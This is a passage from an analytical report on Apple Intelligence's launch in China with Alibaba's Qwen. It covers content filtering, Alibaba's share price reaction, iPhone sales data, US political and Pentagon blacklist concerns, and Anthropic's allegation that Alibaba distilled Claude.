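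The November reviews covered only everyday subjects, so they don't show how the service handles politics. 爱范儿 asked for a travel plan and information about a skincare product, and 徐 asked about sleep, clothes and an invitation.

### The filter that Alibaba was supposed to supply

In February 2025, Bloomberg described a different kind of control. Apple's own models would run on the phone, and Alibaba would add a layer of software that checked their output and altered it where the government objected. The authorities could also require updates to this layer. BGR summarised the plan that June. Some of it matches the finished product:

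| Plan reported in 2025 | What is known in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Apple's own models run on the phone | Confirmed by Apple |
| Baidu handles Visual Intelligence | Partly right: Baidu searches for similar pictures, but Qwen answers questions |
| The Chinese operator of iCloud handles server features | No sign of this in the first release |
| The rules apply only to devices bought in China | Partly right: location and account can also matter |
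| Alibaba filters the output of Apple's models | Not confirmed |

The filter matters most and is the hardest part to check from outside. Apple has probably included some kind of filter, since on-device services are supposed to check their output. Alibaba would be an obvious supplier because it already has to filter Qwen's answers, but Apple could have written its own software.

Reuters reported that Apple trained a separate model for China, so its plan may also have changed. Some of the control that Bloomberg expected from a separate layer could now come from the model's training. A company would still need a filter to catch the model's mistakes and subjects that become sensitive after training.

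The size of the download doesn't show whether it includes a keyword list, because the list could be too small to make a noticeable difference. A phone needs about 7 gigabytes of files for the Chinese features, according to *国行苹果AI测试*, by the financial news outlet 科创板日报 (2026). The standard requires a list of at least 10,000 keywords. If each keyword has four Chinese characters of 3 bytes each, that minimum list would take up 10,000 × 4 × 3 = 120,000 bytes, or less than one fifty-thousandth of the download.

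Bloomberg's point about updates fits the published rules, under which a phone has to accept new keywords when it is online. If a scandal made an official's name sensitive overnight, the provider could add it to the list without replacing the model or waiting for the next version of iOS. The authorities could make a company send out a particular update without having to approve every one.

### The critics and Apple's reply

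9to5Mac argued in August that China permits only Chinese AI models, probably so that the government can monitor their use. It therefore thought Apple's usual privacy protections were unlikely to apply. It compared this with Siri AI, where Apple promises that neither Apple nor Google can see users' requests.

9to5Mac was right that Qwen users don't get the protection of Private Cloud Compute, but ChatGPT users don't get it either. The difference in China is that users have to sign in and the company holding their requests has little chance of resisting the state. 9to5Mac's premise is overstated, because the regulator's list included services from Apple and Samsung. There is also no public evidence that monitoring was the reason for the rules, which deal at length with what AI systems produce.

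Apple has answered such criticism many times by saying that it follows the law wherever it does business. Tim Cook said this in 2017, after Apple removed apps that helped people in China get round internet blocks. In 2024, Apple removed WhatsApp and Threads from its Chinese app store on the regulator's orders, and said it had to obey local laws "even when we disagree".

This explains why Apple complies, but the law does not force it to offer AI features in China. Apple can reasonably reply that its customers could already use Qwen's app, and that they now also get tools that work without sending their text to anyone. That is a good defence of the optional link to Qwen, but a weaker defence of a political filter in Apple's own writing tools, if there is one. Users can decline to send a question to Alibaba, but they might have to give up Apple Intelligence altogether to avoid the filter.

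## How did share prices react, and what does that show?

Alibaba's US-listed shares closed about 4.8% higher on 15 July 2026, adding roughly $13 billion to its market value. But Chinese shares in New York generally rose strongly that day, and the Apple news probably explains less than half of Alibaba's gain.

### 15 July by the clock

TechNode published its report at 4:45 p.m. Hong Kong time, after trading in Alibaba's shares there had ended for the day. In New York, where the shares also trade, it was 4:45 a.m. and premarket trading had just begun.

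| New York time | Price | Gain since the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July, close | $112.32 | – |
| 5:25 a.m. | not given | almost 6% |
| Before the opening, time not given | $116.43 | 3.66% |
| 9:57 a.m. | $120.33 | 7.13% |
| Day's high | $121.22 | 7.9% |
| Close | about $117.70 | 4.8% |

The two premarket figures come from 新浪网 and from *Why Is Alibaba Stock Surging Wednesday?*, an article on the website of the broker Webull. The business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported the price at 9:57. *Alibaba Group (NYSE:BABA) Trading 4.8% Higher* (Rich, 2026) gives the other prices.

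These reports are consistent with each other because they all measure the change from the same previous close, but at different times. Few people trade at 5:25 in the morning, so a few orders can move the price a long way. The 6% in 香港商報's *阿里美股盤前升6% 千問傳集成至Apple智能* (2026) probably dates from those early trades. The 3.7% that TNW reported under a headline of 4% matches Webull's figure.

Rich describes the last price as "mid-day trading", but the article appeared at 5:41 p.m., after the market had closed. *全球市场* (2026), 东方财富网's summary of the day's closing prices, supports that price. It lists Alibaba and Apple among the shares that rose more than 4%, and Baidu among those that rose more than 1%.

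### Separating the news from the market

To estimate how much a piece of news moved a share, economists subtract the return that they would have expected without it. What remains is called the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (beta × index return)

Beta measures how strongly a share usually moves with the index. Rich gives Alibaba a beta of 0.51, so Alibaba would normally rise about 0.5% when the American market rises 1%. The S&P 500 rose 0.38% on 15 July. Alibaba's expected return was therefore 0.51 × 0.38% = 0.19%, and its abnormal return was 4.79% − 0.19% = 4.60%. On this calculation, nearly all of the gain came from the news.

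The S&P 500 is a poor benchmark for Alibaba because Chinese shares often move together for reasons unrelated to the US market. The Nasdaq Golden Dragon China index, which tracks US-listed companies that do most of their business in China, rose 2.92%. If Alibaba normally moves one-for-one with that index (a beta of 1), the abnormal return falls to 4.79% − 2.92% = 1.87%.

Rich puts Alibaba's market value at $282.56 billion, apparently at the day's last price. That implies a value of about $269.6 billion the evening before, and 1.87% of that is $5.0 billion.

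| Comparison | Expected return | Abnormal return | In market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.79% | $12.9 billion |
| S&P 500, beta of 0.51 | 0.19% | 4.60% | $12.4 billion |
| Golden Dragon index, beta of 1 | 2.92% | 1.87% | $5.0 billion |
| Wind's index of leading Chinese tech shares, beta of 1 | 3.82% | 0.97% | $2.6 billion |

The Golden Dragon figure is the most reasonable of the four, but it is slightly too low because the index includes Alibaba. If Alibaba made up a tenth of the index, the other companies would have risen about 2.7% on average, leaving an abnormal return of 2.1%, or $5.6 billion.

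The Apple news could also have lifted other Chinese shares, so subtracting the index may remove part of the effect. 金融界 listed AI partnerships among the reasons for the Chinese rally. But the biggest gainers included Miniso, a variety store chain, and KE Holdings, which runs a property platform. Tencent, which has no known part in the deal, gained nearly 5%, while Baidu, which had just confirmed that it was working with Apple, gained less than 2%. If investors had been buying Chinese shares because of Apple, Baidu should have gained more.

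A more likely cause was the US inflation data published that day. Producer prices had risen 5.5% over the year to June, below the forecast of 6.2%, which made an interest rate rise less likely. 金融界 called this the market's biggest catalyst, but ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 7/15/2026* (2026) credited strong profit reports from big companies.

The best evidence that the Apple news had some effect is that Alibaba's shares were already up almost 6% at 5:25 a.m., before the US government published inflation data at 8:30. S&P 500 futures, which are bets on where the index will go, were up only 0.09% in Webull's premarket report. Some of Alibaba's early gain may still have had other causes, because Hong Kong had completed a full day of trading since New York last closed.

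The effect also faded during the day. At 10:04 a.m. Alibaba was up more than 7% and the Golden Dragon index more than 3%, a gap of about four percentage points, according to 第一财经's *纳斯达克中国金龙指数涨超3%* (2026). By the close, Alibaba had lost about a third of that gain while the index had barely moved from its 10:04 level, which narrowed the gap to less than two points.

A gap of that size is not unusual for Alibaba. On 12 November 2026 its Hong Kong shares fell 6.76% while the Hang Seng Tech index of technology companies fell 2.36%, as 金融界 reported, although nothing had gone wrong with the Apple deal. The effect on 15 July was probably positive, but it could have been close to zero, because the evidence is a single day's prices.

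The method is nearly useless for Apple, because ordinary fluctuations in its share price are large enough to hide any plausible effect of the Chinese launch. Apple's shares closed at a record high, but Google, Meta and Amazon also rose more than 3%. At 10:46 a.m. Microsoft was slightly ahead of Apple, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股市值排名前列的股票多数上涨，苹果涨3%* (2026). Before the opening, when the approval was the main news about the company, Apple had gained only about 1%. Webull's *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared for China* puts Apple's market value at $4.6 trillion, so even a 1% gain is $46 billion, more than three times Alibaba's gain.

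### How much did investors already expect?

Share prices respond only to the part of the news that investors did not expect. By July 2026 investors had known for 17 months that Apple had chosen Alibaba, so the main surprise was that the regulator had cleared the service.

| Trading day | News | Alibaba | Index | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2025 | Report that Apple has chosen Alibaba | about +8.5% | – | – |
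| 17 June 2025 | Qwen3 models for Apple's MLX software | +2.3% | −0.1% | 2.4 |
| 15 July 2026 | Filing complete, Qwen confirmed | +4.8% | +2.9% | 1.9 |
| 2 November 2026 | Partnership announced two days earlier | +2.5% | +2.3% | 0.2 |
| 5 November 2026 | Test version released the day before | +8.5% | +5.6% | 2.9 |

The July row compares New York prices with the Golden Dragon index. The other rows use Hong Kong prices and, where an index figure is given, the Hang Seng Tech index. All are closing figures except those for June 2025, which Reuters took during trading.

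The largest gain followed the first report of the deal, as one would expect if investors priced in most of the deal's value then. Even that gain is hard to interpret, because DeepSeek's success had already set off a rally in Chinese technology shares.

The June 2025 gain had little to do with Apple Intelligence, since Alibaba had only released models for developers. Alibaba's New York shares had also risen 2.7% on Monday, so its Hong Kong shares may have been catching up on Tuesday.

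Investors already knew about the filing and the iPhone permits when Apple and Alibaba announced their partnership on Saturday 31 October 2026, so the announcement mainly gave them a date. On Monday Alibaba rose 2.47% and Tencent 2.24%, according to 金融界. Alibaba gained only 0.23 percentage points more than Tencent, so very little of its rise can be attributed to the Apple news.

Three days later, 新浪财经's *阿里巴巴-W午前涨超7%* (2026) linked a much larger rise to the launch of the test version. That explanation is doubtful because the test version had come out the day before, so investors in Hong Kong could already have responded to it. 金融界 also reported that Xiaomi, which competes with Apple in phones, rose 8.83% on 5 November, more than Alibaba did. The games company NetEase rose 9.07%.

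The value of the whole deal cannot reliably be worked out from the July figure of $5.0 billion, because nobody knows how likely investors already thought it was that Apple Intelligence would launch in China with Qwen. If they had put the chance at 50% and the approval made the launch certain, the $5.0 billion would be half of the deal's value, and the whole would be worth $10 billion. If they had put the chance at 80%, the $5.0 billion would be only the remaining fifth, and the whole would be worth $25 billion. The calculation also magnifies any error in the $5.0 billion.

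Alibaba's shares were also recovering before the approval. Webull's figures imply an average price of about $103.50 over the previous 20 trading days, and the shares had already closed well above that on 14 July. Some investors may have heard about the filing, which was reportedly complete on 8 July. But Webull gave smaller losses in Alibaba's rapid-delivery business and growth in its cloud business as reasons for investors' improved mood.

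Any gain from the deal in July did not protect shareholders from a fall in November. The Hong Kong shares traded at HK$82.9 on 20 November, according to 中金在线's *港股异动丨阿里逆势涨近3%* (2026). That was 23% below their price on the morning of 5 November.

### What could Alibaba earn from the deal?

Apple and Alibaba have not disclosed the financial terms. Apple's arrangements with its American partners suggest two possibilities. Bloomberg reported in June 2024 that Apple and OpenAI were not paying each other for the link to ChatGPT. OpenAI instead got access to iPhone users, some of whom might later buy a subscription. In November 2025, Bloomberg reported that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year for the technology behind the new Siri. Neither report was based on a published contract.

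Qwen's role in Siri and Writing Tools resembles ChatGPT's, so Alibaba may not receive a fee for it. Alibaba has also reportedly helped train Apple's Chinese model, which is more like Google's work for Apple, and Apple may well pay for that.

Even a fee as large as Google's, $1 billion or roughly 7 billion yuan, would be small for Alibaba. Alibaba's revenue in the three months to September 2026 was 271.5 billion yuan, according to 中金在线. At that rate, the fee would add about 0.6% to a year's revenue.

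The deal could still justify the rise in the share price. Rich gives a price-earnings ratio of 19.33, meaning investors were paying $19.33 for each dollar of Alibaba's annual profit. At that ratio, $5.0 billion of market value corresponds to about $260 million of extra profit a year. A Google-sized fee could easily cover this. Without a fee, Alibaba would have to earn that profit in other ways.

Alibaba might earn money from the deal through cloud computing. Citi, the American bank, expects wider use of Qwen to create more work for Alibaba's data centres, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Plans China Qwen Tests as Citi Keeps Alibaba Buy Rating* (2026). But that work brings in income only if somebody pays for it. Suppose 50 million iPhone owners each send Qwen three requests a day, and each request costs Alibaba 0.01 yuan to answer. The total would be about 550 million yuan a year, which Alibaba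 would have to cover if neither Apple nor the users paid. Investors are already concerned about Alibaba's spending. The company's adjusted earnings for the September quarter missed forecasts because of AI investment, according to Proactive's *Alibaba beats revenue estimates but misses earnings forecasts as AI investment weighs* (2026).

New customers may be worth more. Alibaba has ruled out training on their requests, so it gains mainly if people who sign in to Qwen on an iPhone move on to Qwen's own app and then to Alibaba's shops. People who use Qwen only inside Siri may bring in very little.

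The last benefit is reputation. Citi's analysts called Apple's choice a strong endorsement of Alibaba's AI, according to 中金在线. A company choosing a cloud provider may well be impressed that Apple tested several Chinese models and settled on Qwen. This benefit could outlast the others, but no one can measure it from Alibaba's accounts.

The published summaries of Citi's note do not put a figure on any of this. Citi also has reasons to favour Alibaba, since banks that recommend shares often want business from the same companies, and Citi helped manage Alibaba's stock market listing in 2014. Of the 23 analyst ratings that Rich counts, 18 recommended buying the shares, five holding them and none selling. The average price target was $186.90, 59% above the closing price on 15 July. The individual targets that Rich lists date from March to May, so they are not estimates of what the July approval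 was worth.

A week after the approval, Simply Wall St's *Alibaba Group Holding (BABA) Is Up 5.0% After Apple Selects Qwen* (2026) credited the Apple deal in its headline. The article also reported that, in the same few days, Alibaba had previewed Qwen 3.8 Max, which Alibaba ranked just behind Anthropic's Fable 5. The new model could have raised the share price even without the Apple deal, and a gain measured over several days can't be divided between the two. Simply Wall St also estimated that the shares were worth $191.56 each, but it based this on forecasts of Alibaba's total revenue and profit in 2029, not on any income from Apple.

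## Does Apple need these features to sell iPhones in China?

Apple had its best iPhone year ever in China without these features, so the sales figures offer little evidence that the iPhone was struggling there. The features may still help Apple win or keep some buyers, particularly of its most expensive phones.

### The argument that the iPhone lost buyers

Jing Daily's *Apple gets approval for Alibaba-powered iPhone AI tools in China* presented the launch as a bet that Qwen could help Apple narrow Huawei's lead. The reasoning is that while Apple's features were switched off, people who wanted AI on their phones had a reason to buy from a Chinese maker.

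Apple's revenue in Greater China, which includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, fell from $74.2 billion in the 2022 financial year to $64.4 billion in 2025, according to its annual reports. During that time, Huawei, which American sanctions had cut off from advanced chips, returned to the market for expensive phones.

But the dates don't fit the argument very well. Apple's annual revenue in the region had already fallen to $67.0 billion by September 2024, so about three quarters of the fall came before Apple Intelligence was available anywhere. At that time, iPhones in China had much the same software as iPhones in the United States.

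### Apple's revenue in 2026

Sales then recovered strongly while the features were still missing. The September figures in the table come from TechNode's *Apple’s Greater China revenue rises 21% but misses expectations* (2026), and the June revenue is calculated from the 6.8% fall between the two quarters that TechNode reports. The other revenue figures are from Apple's quarterly results.

| Quarter ending | Revenue in Greater China | Change from a year earlier |
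|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $25.5 billion | +38% |
| March 2026 | $20.5 billion | +28% |
| June 2026 | about $18.8 billion | about +22% |
| September 2026 | $17.5 billion | +21% |

Apple's sales in Greater China grew 28% over the full financial year, according to the Chinese version of its earnings call published by 东方财富网. Its worldwide revenue grew 15.1%, according to Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026). Sales therefore grew faster in Greater China, where most of Apple's customers had no Apple Intelligence, than in the rest of the world, where most could use it. China's growth rate was higher partly because the previous year was weak, but if the features were decisive, one would expect sales to have grown faster elsewhere.

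The September quarter disappointed investors, because analysts had expected $18.75 billion. But it is weak evidence of a problem with AI. Apple's revenue in the region also fell almost 6% between the June and September quarters of 2025. The latest quarter included only about a week of iPhone 18 sales, according to 金融界's *苹果新CEO首份财报* (2026), so it mostly reflects demand for older models.

On the earnings call, Apple also reported a September-quarter record for the number of iPhone owners in mainland China who upgraded to a new one. This suggests that existing customers were not waiting for the AI features. It is weaker evidence of whether Apple was winning customers from Huawei.

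### Phones shipped and market share

Revenue can rise because a company sells more phones or charges more for them. Apple no longer publishes how many iPhones it sells, so outsiders rely on research firms' estimates of shipments, the phones that makers send to shops and distributors.

In the second quarter of 2026, Apple's shipments in China rose 24.4% from a year earlier, according to Tolomia. The whole market shrank by 4.3% in the same quarter, according to the research firm IDC. No AI launch can explain Apple's gain, because the regulator did not publish its list until July.

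The third quarter was worse for nearly everyone. IDC's *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026) gives these preliminary figures:

| Maker | Share, third quarter 2025 | Share, third quarter 2026 | Change in shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 15.2% | 21.1% | +17.3% |
| Apple | 15.8% | 17.8% | −4.3% |
| Oppo | 15.9% | 15.5% | −17.6% |
| Vivo | 17.2% | 15.3% | −24.9% |
| Xiaomi | 14.7% | 13.8% | −20.4% |
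| Honor | 14.4% | 13.0% | −24.2% |

Apple shipped fewer phones, but its share rose because the overall market shrank faster. IDC's percentages imply that the market fell from about 68.4 million phones to 57.9 million, and Apple's shipments from about 10.8 million to 10.3 million. Omdia, a rival research firm, counted 59.3 million phones and a 12% fall, according to 金融界's *2026年三季度国内手机出货量同比下滑15.4%，华为成前六大厂商中唯一正增长品牌* (2026). Even on Omdia's figures, it was the market's weakest third quarter since 2013.

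Huawei shipped about 1.8 million more phones than a year earlier. All other brands combined shipped about 12.3 million fewer, and Apple accounted for only half a million of that decline. The totals don't show which customers switched to which brand, but they make it unlikely that most of Huawei's new buyers came from Apple.

The other four makers' results are the hardest to reconcile with the common argument that Apple needs AI features to sell iPhones in China. Oppo, Vivo, Xiaomi and Honor all offered AI features there, but their shipments still fell by between 18% and 25%, while Apple suffered little visible harm from lacking them.

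### The price of memory

Price is a better explanation for much of this. Memory chip costs rose sharply in 2026, so phone makers raised prices or used cheaper parts. Apple held its prices at first, which made iPhones look like better value than Android phones that had just become more expensive. It could do this more easily than rivals that earn little on each phone.

Huawei's results fit this explanation too. 凤凰网's *成本压顶，Q3中国手机出货大跌15.4%，华为成唯一双位数增长品牌* (2026) reported that IDC credited Huawei's growth to its wide range of phones and relatively modest price rises. IDC attributed Apple's small decline to fewer new models, though it said buyers had received those models better than expected.

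Holding prices steady can't explain Apple's whole year, because the company eventually raised them. Snell (2026) points out in *He admit it!* that Apple increased prices across its range while also accepting lower profit margins, and that nobody outside Apple can tell how much of its revenue growth came from the higher prices. The increases are probably one reason Apple's revenue in Greater China could rise 21% in a quarter when IDC reported a fall in its Chinese phone shipments. The revenue figure also includes sales of other products, such as the Mac.

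Demand has also moved towards expensive phones, which helps Apple whatever software it offers. Phones costing more than $600 gained 7.1 percentage points of market share in the third quarter, while those under $200 lost 13.9 points, according to 凤凰网's *Q3中国手机出货再跌15.2%，但600美元以上高端机却卖爆了* (2026). But Apple faces competition from Oppo, whose shipments above $600 had at least doubled from a year earlier for three quarters in a row. If AI features sway buyers, they probably matter most among these expensive phones, where makers have fewer other ways to stand out.

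The missing features could still have had a modest effect. If they put off one in twenty people who would otherwise have bought an iPhone, Apple would have lost about 540,000 sales in the third quarter, slightly more than its total decline from the year before. In the second quarter, growth of 24% would have hidden a loss of that size.

### What Chinese phones already offer

The leading Chinese makers have offered tools for translating, summarising and editing photos for some time, so Apple's December release mostly catches up with them. Their assistants also have functions of their own:

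| Maker | Assistant | Example of what it does |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Xiaoyi | answers questions about a picture or document that the user drags onto it |
| Xiaomi | Super XiaoAi | answers questions about the screen, and controls Xiaomi's home appliances |
| Oppo | Xiaobu | saves what is on the screen so that the user can ask about it later |
| Vivo | Lanxin Xiao V | looks up something that the user circles on the screen |
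| Nubia | Doubao, made by ByteDance | taps through other companies' apps to complete a task |

The Nubia phone was the most ambitious. ByteDance released its assistant on the phone in December 2025 as a technical preview for the industry and enthusiasts. A user could ask the assistant to compare the price of a kettle in several shops, and it would open each shopping app, read the screen and press the buttons.

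WeChat, Taobao and several banking apps soon restricted ByteDance's screen-reading software. ByteDance argued that the user had given permission, and promised not to store screen contents on its servers or train models on them. The app companies had security and privacy concerns, since a program that reads the screen can see into apps that the phone normally keeps apart. They also had money at stake, because a shopping app earns less from advertising if software visits it instead of a person.

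Assistant makers and app companies are competing to receive the user's request. If someone tells the phone to order a coffee, the company behind the assistant can choose the delivery service, unless the person has already chosen one by opening its app. Alibaba is on both sides, because it owns Taobao, which restricted ByteDance's assistant, and now has Qwen inside Siri.

Apple has kept Siri as the first point of contact on the iPhone, and Siri determines when to offer a request to Qwen. The first Chinese release also avoids most of the dispute that ByteDance started, because it leaves out Siri AI, which performs tasks across several apps.

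### How much people use AI apps

iPhone owners in China never had to do without AI, because they could download a chatbot. According to the research firm QuestMobile, 499 million people a month were using stand-alone AI apps by May 2026, 85.4% more than a year earlier. Doubao had 382 million monthly users, Qwen 167 million and DeepSeek 130 million, as TechNode's *China’s AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026) reported.

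Those three figures add up to 679 million, 180 million more than the total for all the apps, because some people use more than one. Someone who uses all three is counted two extra times, so at least 90 million people must use two or more. Chinese users don't seem very attached to a single chatbot, which should make it easier for an iPhone owner to try Qwen in Siri and to go back to Doubao.

QuestMobile counts phone makers' built-in assistants separately from these apps. The distinction is sensible because monthly user figures include anyone who used a service at least once that month. A built-in assistant gets such users almost automatically, since it is already on the phone and starts at the press of a button. Someone who sets one alarm with Siri in a month could count the same as someone who talks to it every day.

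Users of the stand-alone apps spent an average of 183 minutes a month on them over 92.7 sessions, or about three two-minute sessions a day.

Reach and time spent can rank two products differently. If a phone assistant has 100 million users who each spend five minutes a month on it, and an app has 50 million users who each spend an hour, the assistant has twice the reach, but people spend six times as many minutes in the app. Time spent is also a flawed measure, because an assistant that sets a timer in three seconds has done its job better than one that takes a minute.

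Siri will probably increase the number of people who use Qwen more than the time they spend with it. Siri suits short requests, and people working on a long text may still prefer a chatbot's own app. The popularity of those apps helps explain why the iPhone sold well. A buyer who cared about AI could use Doubao on an iPhone and miss only the functions that need access to the rest of the phone, such as notification summaries or live translation during a call.

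### The iPhone Duo and later models

Apple has more reason to offer the features on its newest phones than on the ones it has already sold. Huawei has more than 70% of China's market for folding phones, so many people considering an iPhone Duo will compare it with a Huawei that has a working AI assistant. People can also do more with AI on a large screen, such as reading a contract on one half and asking questions about it on the other.

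Buyers are also keeping their phones longer, and a person who expects to use a phone until 2030 has reason to care what its software will do by then. In 2024 a Chinese customer could treat Apple Intelligence as a novelty that would arrive eventually, but its absence gets harder to accept with each new model.

Folding phones are still a small part of the Chinese market, however. Makers shipped 1.77 million in the third quarter, about 3% of all phones and 32.7% fewer than a year earlier. IDC expects Apple's entry to help end the decline. If Apple sold 1.77 million folding phones in a quarter, they would equal about 17% of its recent shipments in China.

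For now, the features can hardly increase sales of the Duo, because Apple can't make enough of the phones. On its November call, Apple could not predict when supply would catch up with demand. Apple (2026) named the Duo and Siri AI among its attractions for the holiday season, but customers in China could buy the Duo and not use Siri AI. The shortage suggests that the phone itself was attractive enough.

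Tim Cook, by then Apple's executive chairman, promoted the features in Shanghai on 15 October 2026. John Ternus had replaced him as chief executive on 1 September. According to China Daily, Cook said the first release would include live translation, writing tools and photo clean-up, but not the new Siri. He expected a test version by the end of the month, but it came slightly after that. The newspaper did not report any prediction from him about sales.

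The public release will give only some people a reason to buy a new phone. Apple is adding the features through a free update, so someone with an iPhone 15 Pro from 2023 will get them and may keep that phone longer, while someone with an iPhone 14 has to replace it to get them. Which effect is larger depends on how many people in China still have the older models.

Market share also won't clearly show whether the launch worked. IDC expects phone prices to keep rising and the Chinese market to shrink through most of 2027, with the strongest brands taking customers from the rest. Apple could therefore gain share early next year even if nobody bought an iPhone for its AI. A better test would be to survey new buyers or compare how many iPhone 14 and iPhone 15 Pro owners upgrade.

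## How does the deal fit the rivalry between the United States and China over AI?

American officials questioned Apple about the deal in 2025, and in June 2026, five weeks before the CAC published its list, the Pentagon put Alibaba on a blacklist of Chinese military companies. Neither step stopped Apple. Most of the rules now under discussion in Washington concern American companies that use Chinese AI in the United States, so they would barely affect a service that Apple offers only in China, where the government has much more direct power over it.

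### What Washington asked Apple

In March 2025, a month after Joe Tsai confirmed the deal, Apple executives met the House Select Committee on China. White House officials also raised the deal with the company. Officials wanted to know the deal's terms, what data Apple would share with Alibaba, and whether Apple would sign legal commitments with Chinese regulators. The executives could not answer most of the committee's questions, according to two people quoted in a New York Times report reproduced in ABS News Service's *Apple Turns to Alibaba China for AI* (2025).

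Perhaps the terms were still open or Apple did not want to reveal them. Congressional officials were also alarmed that Apple had already asked the Chinese regulator for approval, because Apple might have made concessions or accepted new obligations under Chinese law. Apple, Alibaba and the White House did not comment on the report.

The critics' argument runs like this:

1. iPhone owners send their requests to Alibaba, which gains users and data.
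2. Alibaba uses the data, and what it learns from working with Apple, to improve its models.
3. The better models help China's military.

Alibaba receives the requests that users agree to send. There is no public information on how many there are, how long Alibaba keeps them or what technical details come with them.

The claim that this data will improve Qwen looks weaker now than it did in 2025. Alibaba has since promised not to train its models on these requests, though outsiders can't verify this. The extra data may also matter less than officials feared, since Qwen's own app already has many users.

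It is harder to judge how much skill Alibaba gains. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that "we just don't want American companies helping Chinese companies run faster". Apple had a motive to help, since a better Qwen would make iPhones in China easier to sell. The only help reported since then came from Alibaba, which supported the training of Apple's Chinese model. But engineers who work together usually learn from each other, and neither company has described the work.

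The military part of the argument depends on Alibaba's ties to the Chinese military, and much of what the American government knows about them is secret. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, called Alibaba a "poster child" for military-civil fusion, China's policy of using civilian companies and research for military purposes. He also accused Apple of ignoring the rights of its Chinese users.

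Officials also worried that the deal would spread chatbots that follow Chinese censorship rules. That would be a serious objection if Apple offered Qwen in other countries, but in China, an iPhone owner who doesn't use Qwen will probably use Doubao or DeepSeek, which have to follow the same rules.

### How good are the replies?

The simplest reply is that the service is confined to China. This addresses the fear that Alibaba would collect Americans' data, but not Allen's concern about Alibaba's progress. iDrop News' *Apple to Launch Apple Intelligence in China amid US Concerns* wrongly gave the collection of Americans' data as the lawmakers' concern.

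Defenders of the deal can also point out that anyone, including the Chinese military and American companies, can download many Qwen models without Apple's help. But Alibaba keeps some of its largest models closed, and the critics were also thinking about future models. If working with Apple improved the next open version, the military could download that one too.

Without the deal, Apple could also lose customers to Huawei and other Chinese phone makers. Yang reported that Vey-Sern Ling of the private bank Union Bancaire Privée said in May 2025 that abandoning the deal would hurt Apple far more than Alibaba. Richard Kramer, an analyst at Arete Research, told the New York Times that people would still buy iPhones, but that having to download separate AI apps would make things harder for Apple. He added that Alibaba, a large online retailer, could also help sell iPhones.

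Apple's record sales in 2026, when the features were still switched off, support Kramer more than Ling. They also weaken Apple's case, since the company evidently could do well in China without the deal. Still, stopping the deal would have hurt an American company somewhat and done little to slow Alibaba, which has plenty of other users. The objections are therefore weaker than they sounded in 2025, unless Alibaba gets something from Apple that neither company has disclosed.

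### Alibaba and the Pentagon's list

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military with operations against American targets. Alibaba denied the accusation, and the newspaper could not verify it.

On 8 June 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu, Apple's two known AI partners in China, to its list of Chinese military companies. The list now has 188 entries, up from roughly 130 a year earlier, according to Tang's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD as aiding Chinese military* (2026). It covers companies that the Chinese military controls and companies that the Pentagon believes contribute to China's defence industry. Alibaba replied that it was not a military company and had no part in military-civil fusion. Baidu called the suggestion that it was a military company "entirely baseless".

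According to *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026), the listing restricts Pentagon contracts with the listed companies and, from 2027, Pentagon purchases of their products through third parties. It does not forbid Apple to work with either company. If the Pentagon bought iPhones from an American dealer in 2027, those phones would connect to ChatGPT, not Qwen, so Apple's arrangement in China should not affect the sale.

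A separate rule barred the Pentagon from doing business with any company whose lobbyists also worked for a listed firm, so lobbyists had to choose between Chinese clients and American defence contractors. Alibaba dismissed dozens of its Washington lobbyists after the listing, according to an unnamed source. On 5 July, Judge Eumi K. Lee temporarily stopped the Pentagon from applying the rule to Alibaba (Fortune, 2026). On 26 October, a federal court granted a preliminary injunction against the rule.

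The injunction left Alibaba on the list. Alibaba sued in San Jose on 23 June to be removed, calling its listing "arbitrary and capricious", according to Cabili's *Alibaba sues the Pentagon to fight its way off the Chinese military blacklist* (2026). In the complaint, quoted in Daily Sabah's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation*, Alibaba says that none of its directors has any military affiliation and that it builds its products for retail, logistics and business computing.

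The Pentagon treats Alibaba as effectively part of the military because the company complies with Chinese technology regulators, according to the BBC's *E-commerce giant Alibaba sues US government over defence blacklist*. If that is a fair summary, the same argument would apply to Apple, which also had to satisfy a Chinese technology regulator. The Pentagon's full case may well be stronger, but courts have not simply accepted its word in similar disputes. In August a judge blocked the listing of the biotech company WuXi AppTec, and an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider the listing of the drone maker DJI.

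For now, the listing is mainly a political risk for Apple. It makes the partnership harder to defend in Washington, and Congress could attach new restrictions to the list. The House Select Committee on China has already called for companies on the list to leave American stock exchanges, which would include Alibaba.

### Anthropic's accusation

Two days after the Pentagon published its list, the American AI company Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee and accused Alibaba of copying the abilities of Claude, Anthropic's AI model (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

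The alleged method is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. For example, a developer could ask Claude to find the bugs in millions of computer programs and train its own model on the replies. This is much cheaper than working out good answers from scratch. Companies often distil their own models, but Anthropic does not allow competitors to distil Claude.

Anthropic said that people linked to Alibaba and its Qwen lab had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That averages about 26 exchanges a day per account. A programmer who uses Claude at work could have that many in a day, so a single account would not have stood out.

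In February, Anthropic had accused three other Chinese developers of similar campaigns. It counted over 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot AI and 13 million for MiniMax. The alleged Alibaba campaign was about 1.7 times as large as those three combined. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It said the three developers had used resellers that spread their requests over large networks of false accounts.

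Anthropic can see its own account records, so it is well placed to know how Claude was used. How it connected the accounts with Alibaba is less clear, because it has not published the evidence. It also had something to gain, since it competes with Qwen and was asking Congress for tighter export controls. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. China's Commerce Ministry later rejected similar American accusations in a dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

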